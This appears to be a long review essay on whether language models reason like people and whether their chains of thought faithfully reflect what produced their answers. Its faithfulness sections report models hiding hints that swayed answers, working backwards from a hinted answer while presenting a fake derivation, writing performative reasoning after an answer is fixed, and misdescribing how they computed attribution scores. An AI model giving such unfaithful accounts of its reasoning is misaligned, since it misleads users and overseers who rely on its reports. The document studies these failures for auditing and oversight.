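In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a correlation can't show that the models' extra tokens do what people's extra time does. They made the model gpt-oss-120b write longer or shorter chains of thought, or none, on six of de Varda's tasks, and accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, which takes people longer. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions,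 and merely reproduce that pattern.

Hu and Wang answer part of this. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as with and without carrying, in digits and in words. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. Carrying reliably slowed people when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger of the two models showed the same pattern. Hu and Wang also cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate a reasoning model's chains of thought. The smaller models picked up the style, but their average correlation with people's times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the model they imitated. If copying long solutions fully explained the correlation with people's times, the imitators should have done better.

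So the correlation probably reflects more than a habit of writing at length about problems that look hard. It is still weak evidence that models and people reason by the same process, because two different processes can both take longer on the same problems. De Varda and colleagues have said in reply to critics that they are not claiming a shared algorithm. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) finds a similar match on dilemmas in content moderation and makes the same concession.

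The concession matters for the carrying result. A model can write more about a sum that involves carrying because its text follows the school method, even if the network adds the numbers in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 and 59.

Centaur, a language model trained on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, is a more extreme example. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for psychologists' own models. But Vankov and colleagues point to a later test in which Centaur repeated a string of 256 digits perfectly. Most people start to fail at around eight, so Centaur's ability to predict human choices doesn't come from copying human memory.

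### Right answers from unintended rules

To learn how a model reached an answer, researchers have to look for cases in which two processes would give different results. In a Santa Fe Institute study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 grid puzzles meant to be easy for people and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

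With the puzzles written as numbers and programming tools available, OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something unintended, compared with about 7% of people's. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules were more often about cells, rows and values.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw pictures and the models saw numbers, and a person given only numbers might also start sorting them. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were too unclear to classify. The models date from 2025, and the comparison relies on them to state their own rules, though Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. Even so, the scores alone would have made o3 look slightly more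 capable of human abstraction than people are.

When o3 worked from pictures, by contrast, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Someone judging by the grid scores would have concluded that it had missed rules it had found but couldn't apply.

Mondorf and colleagues looked for abstractions of this sort in the models' internal activity and found some. Puzzles that involve moving an object produce similar activity even when their rules and scenes have little in common, and the same is true of recolouring and of removing. These groups mostly didn't match the concepts the researchers had built the puzzles around, such as inside and outside. The results are evidence against the idea that models only match surface patterns. They don't show that models group the puzzles as people do, and the study has no comparable data from human brains.

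### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known case against the models rests on puzzles that get longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models such as R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well with few disks but failed completely with more, at around eight disks in Claude's case. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Near the point of failure, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left.

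Many readers took this as proof that the models only seem to reason. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, spell out the inference: a system that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually as problems grow, so a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching. But their own formula tells against this. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of a perfect solution is about

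p^(2ⁿ − 1)

and for a model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right, that gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model in the table is equally reliable at every step, but its accuracy still collapses within a few disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by giving models an explicit rule for each move and asking for longer and longer stretches of a ten-disk solution. Accuracy fell as it would if small random errors accumulated. A person writing out all 1,023 moves would probably make a mistake too, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't reason.

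Some of Apple's results are harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a puzzle about getting three pairs of people across a river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. (With six or more pairs and a boat for three, that puzzle has no solution, so any failures at those sizes are not evidence of poor reasoning.) *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reran two of the puzzles, suggests that the chains were shorter because the models implicitly registered that the task was beyond them. People also give up on tasks that seem hopeless.

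Utsho and colleagues still found collapses in April 2026, on nine puzzles and with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, which he attributes to a quirk in how companies trained earlier models. The collapse is therefore poor evidence about current models. It was never very good evidence about how models reach their answers, because it mostly reflected how long a model could go without making a mistake.

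### Association and inference

Some philosophers think that how language models work can settle whether they reason like people. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) consider inference to the best explanation, as when you find the lawn wet and conclude that it rained. They argue that a language model only produces the text most likely to follow, given the associations it has learned, and that its answers look like inferences because its training data is full of people's inferences. The model can suggest that it rained, but it has no way to check.

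The last point is right about a model with no tools, and it is a good reason to check the model's hypotheses. But people also infer things without testing them. And "it produces likely text" describes the output, not how the network works out which text is likely. The network might look up something similar or work through the steps, and evidence from inside the models suggests that it can do both at once. Haiku, for example, reached "Austin" both by way of Texas and by a shortcut.

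In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) accept that models form concepts, keep track of facts and sometimes find a general principle that replaces a store of memorised cases. But they add that a new mechanism needn't displace the old ones, and that an answer may come from several working side by side, which they call parallel mechanisms. They conclude that models have a kind of understanding that differs radically from ours. Kambhampati hypothesises that models do "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

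People also mix strategies. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15 but work out 36 + 59. So a mixture alone doesn't make a model unlike a person. Current models match people's ability on a great many problems and partly resemble them in behaviour, but we lack evidence that they use the same strategies or combine them in the same way. In the cases that researchers have examined most closely, such as addition, the process seems to differ.

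### If models did reason like people

Suppose future work shows that a model reasons just as a person does. The next step in the argument is that we should explain the model by its reasons, which in practice usually means the reasons it gives.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and when they asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often don't observe what led to their choice, and instead give a reason based on a common theory about why anyone would choose a pair of stockings.

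The people who defended a face they hadn't chosen, an effect called choice blindness, show that a sincere explanation can still be false. A model that resembled us perfectly would presumably make the same mistake. It would refuse the loan partly because of the sentence about religion, then attribute the refusal to debt, based on the common theory of why lenders refuse people. Likeness to people is therefore no evidence that a model's account of itself is faithful, and on questions like the applicant's it would be a reason for suspicion.

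Human self-reports can still be informative. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can tell you a good deal about what she is attending to, and psychologists use such reports as data. Hu and Wang compare chains of thought to these reports and say that neither has to be a transparent record of the process. That standard seems fair, but it means treating a chain of thought as evidence to be tested against other evidence.

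Psychologists get much of that other evidence by changing what people see and measuring what they do, and removal tests on a model work the same way. In an experiment from *When fast logic meets slow belief*, researchers varied whether participants judged conclusions by logic or by believability, how complex the argument was, and whether logic and belief conflicted. Accuracy was 83% without a conflict and 68% with one. Conflict lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points when people judged by logic and by 12 when they judged by belief. None of the participants could have supplied those numbers by introspection, so the experiment was useful even though they had reasons for their judgments.

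Even if language models reason as people do, it doesn't follow that their reasons alone explain their outputs, because that inference fails for people too. We usually believe what friends tell us about their reasons, and that is enough when little is at stake or when we want to know how the matter looked to them. But researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send out paired applications instead of relying on the employers' own explanations.

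### What likeness would change

Whether models resemble people still matters because it affects what to test. If a model shares our biases, an auditor can use a century of psychology research to decide where to look. For example, a lender might have a written rule to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. An auditor worried about something like belief bias could write four kinds of file, pairing each outcome under the rule (approve or refuse) with details the rule ignores that make the applicant sound either reliable or unreliable. If the model makes more errors when the rule and the impression conflict, the impression is affecting its decisions, which a test that varied only the debts would not reveal.

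If models reason differently from people, an auditor has to check for influences that a person wouldn't think to consider. Models have apparently used a loan's file number and the codes for colours, for example. We often explain other people's behaviour by imagining ourselves in their place, which works only as far as their minds work like ours. The less a model resembles a person, the less we can rely on our sense of what might have influenced it, and the more we need methods such as attribution that don't depend on that sense. Anyone who drops attribution because they think models are like people is relying on the claim about process, which has the weakest support.

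The models' ability also matters, even if they are unlike people in every other way. The better a model gets at combining premises, as with the two about debt, the less we can learn from a list of single scores. An improper influence can also depend on what else is in the file. Suppose the sentence about religion raises the refusal rate by 15 percentage points in the fifth of files that are borderline, and by one point in the rest. The average effect is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 points, which sounds minor, so a borderline applicant who was told only the average would be badly misinformed. To find this, the auditor has to vary religion and debt together.

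Such an interaction wouldn't show that the model had weighed religion as a person might. A simple points score with a cut-off behaves in much the same way, because a small change in score matters most when a case is already near the cut-off. But the auditor can tell the borderline applicant that the sentence probably mattered more in files like theirs without knowing which kind of system the model is.

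## Whether stated reasoning shows what produced the answer

Arcuschin and colleagues used paired loan files to measure how much a sentence about religion shifted Claude's lending decisions. They also checked how often Claude cited religion in its written reasoning, and found that it seldom did. Most of the evidence on stated reasoning comes from more artificial experiments, in which researchers plant the influence themselves.

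### The hint test

The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

The result is a rate:

mention rate = (switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

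Only switches count, because a model that ignores the professor has no influence to report.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues popularized the test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct option was in the same position in every example in the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, which lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option the model had picked.

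Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training in reasoning does seem to make models mention hints more often. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training.

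### Twelve models and 10,276 switches

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights, all current in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints expressed in words produced 10,276 switches. (The sixth only reordered the options and rarely worked.) The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the switches overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

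R1 mentioned the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the studies differed in how they judged whether a hint was mentioned.

The last of these matters a great deal. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had the same 10,276 chains judged in different ways. The looser method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed the remaining chains to a panel of three language models. In the stricter method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

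| What the hint claimed | Mention rate, looser method | Mention rate, stricter method |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a stolen key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

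In the cases involving the professor, the looser method accepted 883 chains that Claude, the stricter judge, rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the looser method rejected. The two can disagree when a chain notes the professor's opinion but then argues for B from the facts, as if the opinion had made no difference. The method also affects which model looks best, since Qwen3.5-27B came first by the looser method and seventh by the stricter one. Published rates, including the well-known 25% and 39%, therefore depend partly on how the chains were judged.

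Whichever judge is used, chance can also cause errors. A model may switch answers just because the prompt has changed, and sometimes it will switch to the hinted option by chance. With one run per version, the test counts this as a failure to mention the hint, although the model did not use it. The problem is worst for weak hints. The claim about an earlier conversation changed about 11% of answers and the stolen key about 54%, so chance switches could make up a larger share of the first group and lower its mention rate.

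Which text people read also matters. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the hint may be missing simply because final answers are short and leave out most of what precedes them. Either way, a lender that shows applicants only the final answer will usually leave out any influence mentioned in the chain of thought.

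How often models report following a hint also depends on how the hint is presented. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models, varying where in the input a preference appeared and how directly it was stated. With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS more often reported deciding to follow the preference, but the gaps between the conditions remained.

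### Asking the model whether it saw the hint

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether models acknowledge hints when asked about them, using 11 models and 9,154 trials. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of responses. When a follow-up message asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said they had 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them.

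Mehta's 20.7% isn't comparable with Young's 69.7%, because Mehta counted every response, including those in which the model ignored the hint. The paper's totals allow a rough correction. In the trials without a specific instruction to look for hints, the models didn't mention the hint in about 3,000 responses, and they gave the hinted answer in only 382 of those. Most of the rest were correct answers, and there is no obvious reason for a response to mention a hint the model ignored.

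Answers to the follow-up question are weak evidence too. The question mentioned that there might have been a hint, and the model could still reread the prompt, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model had detected the hint the first time. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have inflated the rate.

Telling the models in advance to check for hints raised the mention rate to 100% in the main experiment. But when the models got the same instruction in a control with no hints, the software still counted 68.2% of responses as mentioning them. That figure may be much too high, because the software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", which would include "I see no hints". The effect on the answers was less ambiguous. Models given the instruction chose the hinted wrong answer 53.2% of the time, up from 29.5% without it. Mehta did not use the same questions in each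 condition, which may account for some of the difference, but drawing a model's attention to a bad influence could plausibly strengthen it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Suppose a chain of thought leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Does that make it a false account of how the model got there, or a true account with something missing? Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

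- *Causal relevance.* Each step makes a difference. If you can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, it was idle.
- *Causal dependence.* The answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some ulterior factor.
- *Completeness.* The chain discloses every factor that was critical to the answer, though it needn't describe every internal operation.
- *Soundness.* The steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

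They call these jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model may reason badly. They are surely right about soundness, because an accurate report of a bad inference is still accurate.

By the third condition, leaving out the professor makes a chain unfaithful, because the professor's opinion changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network computes many things at once, and any readable text has to compress them. They first reproduced the usual bad result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switches. Then they examined the same behaviour in four other ways:

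| Measure | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replaced the chain with "..." and checked whether the answer changed | It changed for over 20% of the silent chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one |
| Unlearning | Trained the model to forget one step of the chain, then had it answer without a chain | For one model, at least half of the silent chains contained a step that mattered |
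| Repeated sampling | Generated many chains for the same question and checked whether any mentioned the hint | With 16 chains, the chance of a mention was close to 90% for one model and the professor hint |
| Mediation | Combined the original question with the chain written under the hint | The chain carried part of the hint's effect |

A "silent" chain here is one that doesn't mention the hint. Many of the patterns held in smaller follow-up experiments with two larger models, one of them a reasoning model.

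The mediation result is the most informative. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and chain c, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the hint and the chain written in response to it. The hint's effect then has two parts:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose p starts at 0.2, rises to 0.3 when the hint is added but the old chain is kept, and rises to 0.6 when the new chain is paired with the old question. The direct effect is then 0.1 and the indirect effect 0.4, so most of the hint's influence passed through the text. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. This rules out the idea that a chain with no mention of the hint is just added after the model has settled on an answer and has no effect on it.

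A chain of thought can affect the answer without explaining it. Suppose a sentence about an applicant's religion leads the model to write a remark about debt in its chain of thought, and that remark leads to a refusal. The sentence about religion has a large indirect effect on the answer, but an applicant who reads the chain won't learn that religion played a part.

Repeated sampling supports the authors' case less well. If each chain mentions the hint with probability q, the chance that at least one of k chains does so is

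1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

and with q at only 10%, sixteen chains already give 81%. The applicant receives one chain, and it has a 90% chance of being silent. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were a matter of luck, the chance should grow similarly for every kind of hint, whereas for hints in metadata or visual marks it barely grew in the small models. But a very low q produces exactly that flat line. At 0.1%, sixteen chains give under 2%.

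The unlearning measure applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. It can therefore show that a step expresses knowledge the model relies on, but not that writing the step affected the answer.

These measures don't always agree. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked several against whether models acknowledge hints, and one measure of whether the chain was necessary ranked the two test models in the opposite order to what was expected. A more direct approach would be to test whether mentions of a hint correlate with its causal role inside the network. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tried this with 32 chains and found a correlation near zero, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

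Some of the dispute is about what the word "unfaithful" covers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), for instance, calls the omission of a hint incompleteness, which it counts as a type of unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues regard a chain of thought that hides a memorised shortcut as "lossy, not false" and still useful once someone has validated it, but they regard one that rationalises a biased answer as actively misleading.

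Stated reasoning can be false as well as incomplete. In their clearest example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. The derivation falsely presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation, and adding detail elsewhere would not correct that step.

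Stated reasoning can be incomplete without being false. If religion made the difference in a decision about an applicant, a chain of thought that lists only the applicant's debts as counting against them may be true but incomplete, while one that gives the debts as the sole reason is false. Barez and colleagues reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a dangerous risk. That seems right for high-stakes uses, and their survey suggests that researchers often take the risk. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers.

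### Which steps matter

A chain of reasoning that mentions everything important may still mislead a reader about which parts affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's reasoning on a geometry problem. It contains two similar-sounding remarks, one about a possible error in the setup and a later one about possibly having misplaced point A. The first had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer, and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

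They measure a step's importance as its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning. If s is the text so far and a the next step, then

advantage(a) = P(same final answer | s followed by a) − P(same final answer | s)

They estimate both probabilities by having the model continue from each point 50 times. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it moves the probability by more than ten percentage points. Unlike the distance between answer distributions in *Thought Anchors*, advantage shows whether a step moves the model towards its final answer or away from it.

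Consequential steps are rare, making up about 1.8% of the steps in mathematics problems answered by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could identify these steps by reading the text. Without special training, even the best judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Training helped, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When the better trained judges flagged the top 0.5% of steps, 55–60% of the flagged steps in wrong solutions were consequential, which is about as good as the noise permits. In correct solutions, only 8–16% were. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the model often produces the bad answer abruptly at the end, which is easy to spot.

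The study used language models as readers, so it doesn't show how well people would do. Advantage also captures only one kind of importance. A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because the model was certain to write it eventually.

The same measure can be applied to the hint test. Du and colleagues showed Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, and added a hint that the author was not in the wrong. Agreement with the hint rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In the remaining responses, no step changed the likely answer much, even if it mentioned the hint. A chain can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the hint in a sentence that had little effect of its own on the answer.

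### Reasoning after the answer is fixed

A zero advantage in those cases shows only that the model would reliably reach the same answer, perhaps after a lot of necessary work. It doesn't show whether the model had settled on that answer before it wrote anything. To find out what a model would answer at a given moment, researchers have to interrupt it or examine its internal state.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did both with R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At points throughout each chain, they compared three predictions of the final answer: one from a probe trained on the model's internal activity, one from forcing the model to answer immediately, and one from a second language model that checked whether the text so far indicated an answer.

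On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the text contained any sign of the answer. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three separate times. The probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% from the end of the question onward. On graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compare the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew. A difference of zero means that the answer becomes apparent in the text at the same rate as in the model's internal state. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on general knowledge and 0.227 on science.

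They call the first kind of reasoning performative. The word suggests pretence, which the evidence doesn't require. A person who knows the answer to a quiz question may still run through the other options before committing. But stopping the model once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on the general-knowledge questions and left accuracy similar, so most of that text had little to do with getting the answer right. This agrees with what Datta and colleagues found when they interrupted a small model.

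Frequent expressions of doubt in a chain of reasoning are some evidence of real uncertainty. In R1's general-knowledge responses, reconsidering, backtracking or sudden realisation made up 4.5% of steps where the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point, and 2.0% where it stayed above that throughout. Written doubt is much weaker evidence of when the model changed course. In some settings it tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, in others it came first, and often there was no clear relation.

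Stated reasoning tends to be more informative where the model couldn't do the task without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) ties the reasoning's causal role to the difficulty of the task. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025), researchers inserted flawed steps into a small model's reasoning about whether requests for music playlists were safe. The disturbance to the model's internal activity lasted longer in hard cases than in easy ones, where it soon faded. This difference is partly a result of the study's design, since a case counted as hard only if tampering with the reasoning damaged the model's performance.

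The models in the mortgage audit gave their verdicts before any reasons, so a model can decide loan applications without first writing out its reasoning, though the audit doesn't show whether it decides them well. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the model needed three pages about debt to reach the refusal.

### What a reader may infer

Silence about a factor is evidence that it played no part only if the model usually mentions such factors when they do. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that religion affected a particular refusal, and that the model never cites religion when it had no effect. If m is the rate at which the model cites religion when it did have an effect, then after reading a chain that doesn't mention it, the auditor should put the chance at

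0.2 × (1 − m) / [0.2 × (1 − m) + 0.8]

If m is 12.4%, the figure from the paired loan files, the chance falls from 20% to 18%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from reading the chain. If m is 90%, the chance falls to about 2%. The auditor can't determine m from the chain itself, and the rate for one factor doesn't reliably predict the rate for another. The same twelve models mentioned the stolen answer key in 79.4% of switches but mentioned their supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. Measuring the rate for religion requires varying religion in the input.

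Readers learn more when the stated reasoning mentions a factor than when it omits one. If the reasoning cites a loan applicant's religion as a ground for refusal, the lender has good reason to investigate, even though that sentence may turn out to have made no difference to the answer.

Readers can also learn from a chain of reasoning that contradicts itself. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and, a few lines later, uses the correct value of 13 without comment. The final answer is right, but the reader can tell from the text alone that the model didn't reach it by the written steps.

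The difference between two answers is harder to explain from the text. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared responses in which a model reached opposite answers to the same question. The step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar and only the final attribution changed, though GPT-4o was the one clear exception. Claude's two paragraphs about the debt-to-income ratio fit this pattern, so an applicant who asks why the other file passed needs evidence other than the stated reasoning.

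The chain of thought does supply an argument that a loan officer can check on its merits, and a list of factors that may have influenced the answer. An engineer can change each factor and run the model again, and should also test factors that nobody would expect the chain of thought to disclose.

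## Which explanations predict what happens when the input changes

A list of attribution scores and a paragraph about debt are hard to compare directly, but both imply predictions about applications the model hasn't seen. If the debt-to-income ratio has the highest score, deleting it should change the verdict more than deleting anything else. If the paragraph gives high debt as the reason for refusal, the same applicant with half the debt should do better. Researchers can make the change, run the model again and see which explanation predicted the result. No other test covers such different kinds of explanation, although the results depend heavily on what researchers change and who makes the predictions.

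### Deletion and simulation

Deletion measures test a ranking of the input's parts. Let R be the parts that an explanation ranks highest, and p the probability of the model's original answer. Then

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without R)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(R alone)

A good ranking scores high on the first measure, which is how much the answer's probability drops when R, the top-ranked part of the input, is removed. It scores low on the second, which is how much the probability drops when only R is kept. Suppose a model refuses a loan with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.35 if the debt-to-income ratio is removed from the file, and to 0.85 if everything else is removed. Ranking the ratio first therefore scores 0.55 on the first measure and 0.05 on the second. The two measures can disagree when either of two factors is enough for a refusal, because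 removing only one of them changes little.

Prose explanations usually contain no ranking, so researchers test them for counterfactual simulatability. A predictor (a person or another language model) sees an input and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer a changed input, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues give the example of two heart patients who differ only in age and get different diagnoses from the same model. An explanation of the first diagnosis would help a predictor foresee the second if it stressed age, but would suggest the same diagnosis for both patients if it mentioned only chest pain.

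The explanation's value is the gain in the predictor's accuracy. Since an already accurate predictor has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide by that room:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%, so the explanation has removed 30% of the errors.

### Attribution against random scores

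Huang and Chan used deletion measures to compare eight attribution methods with random scores, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B across five datasets. Before they corrected for the number of words each method keeps, random scores kept 80 words of a film review on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Without this correction, random scores beat every method on sufficiency except the one Huang and Chan had designed.

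Their correction raises each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen for each method so that the m scores average a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models. On comprehensiveness, though, three of the eight methods averaged below random scores on Llama, and two did on Mistral. Even on sufficiency, the methods beat random scores only when about half the words or more stayed in the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the wrong words highest. Either way, five highlighted words in a long review are a poor guide to what the model would do if given only those words.

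### Matching records

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on this task, using ten datasets that included products, restaurants and invented books. A model might have to decide whether a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are the same camera. It also had to score how much each field or word mattered, and edit the records so that its answer would flip. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: plainly, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with ten worked examples.

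The scores were unstable. Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. A model's ranking of whole fields was also often almost unrelated to its ranking of the words in those fields.

To test faithfulness, they removed the top-ranked 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plotted how well the model still matched records. If the ranking is right, performance should collapse early, making the area under the curve small. They tested the suggested edits by applying them and checking whether the answer flipped. They compared the self-explanations with three post-hoc methods. LEMON masks features and fits a simple formula to the results, CERTA copies values from a third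 record until the answer flips, and MINUN searches for the shortest series of edits that flips it.

| Explanation | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Edits to whole fields that flipped the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanations | 0.13–0.32 | 63–81% |
| Post-hoc methods, and the hybrid described below | below 0.1 | 82–100% |

Part of this gap comes from the design of the comparison. CERTA returns an edit only after the edit has changed the model's answer, so it is bound to score perfectly on every dataset. The result for self-explanations is more informative. When models suggested changes to reverse their own decisions, the changes failed between about a fifth and over a third of the time. If the failure rate is similar for loan files and product records, many refused applicants who followed such advice would be refused again.

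With two of the three prompts, Claude's self-explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when someone checking the system needs them most. The post-hoc methods showed almost no such difference.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5's replies mostly described running LIME and included formulas, but several described the values as "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run the full algorithm. Llama's replies changed from record to record. The researchers conclude that none of the models had used a formal attribution method.

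### Ellmer

Post-hoc methods cost far more than self-explanations because each masked or edited record takes another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid, Ellmer, that uses the self-explanations to decide where to look:

1. Prompt the model in all three ways, and take the k highest-scoring features from each self-explanation. For fields, k starts at half the total, and for words it starts at five.
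2. Keep the k features that appear most often in the three lists.
3. If the scores of these features add up to too little (0.5 is the threshold), increase k and try again.
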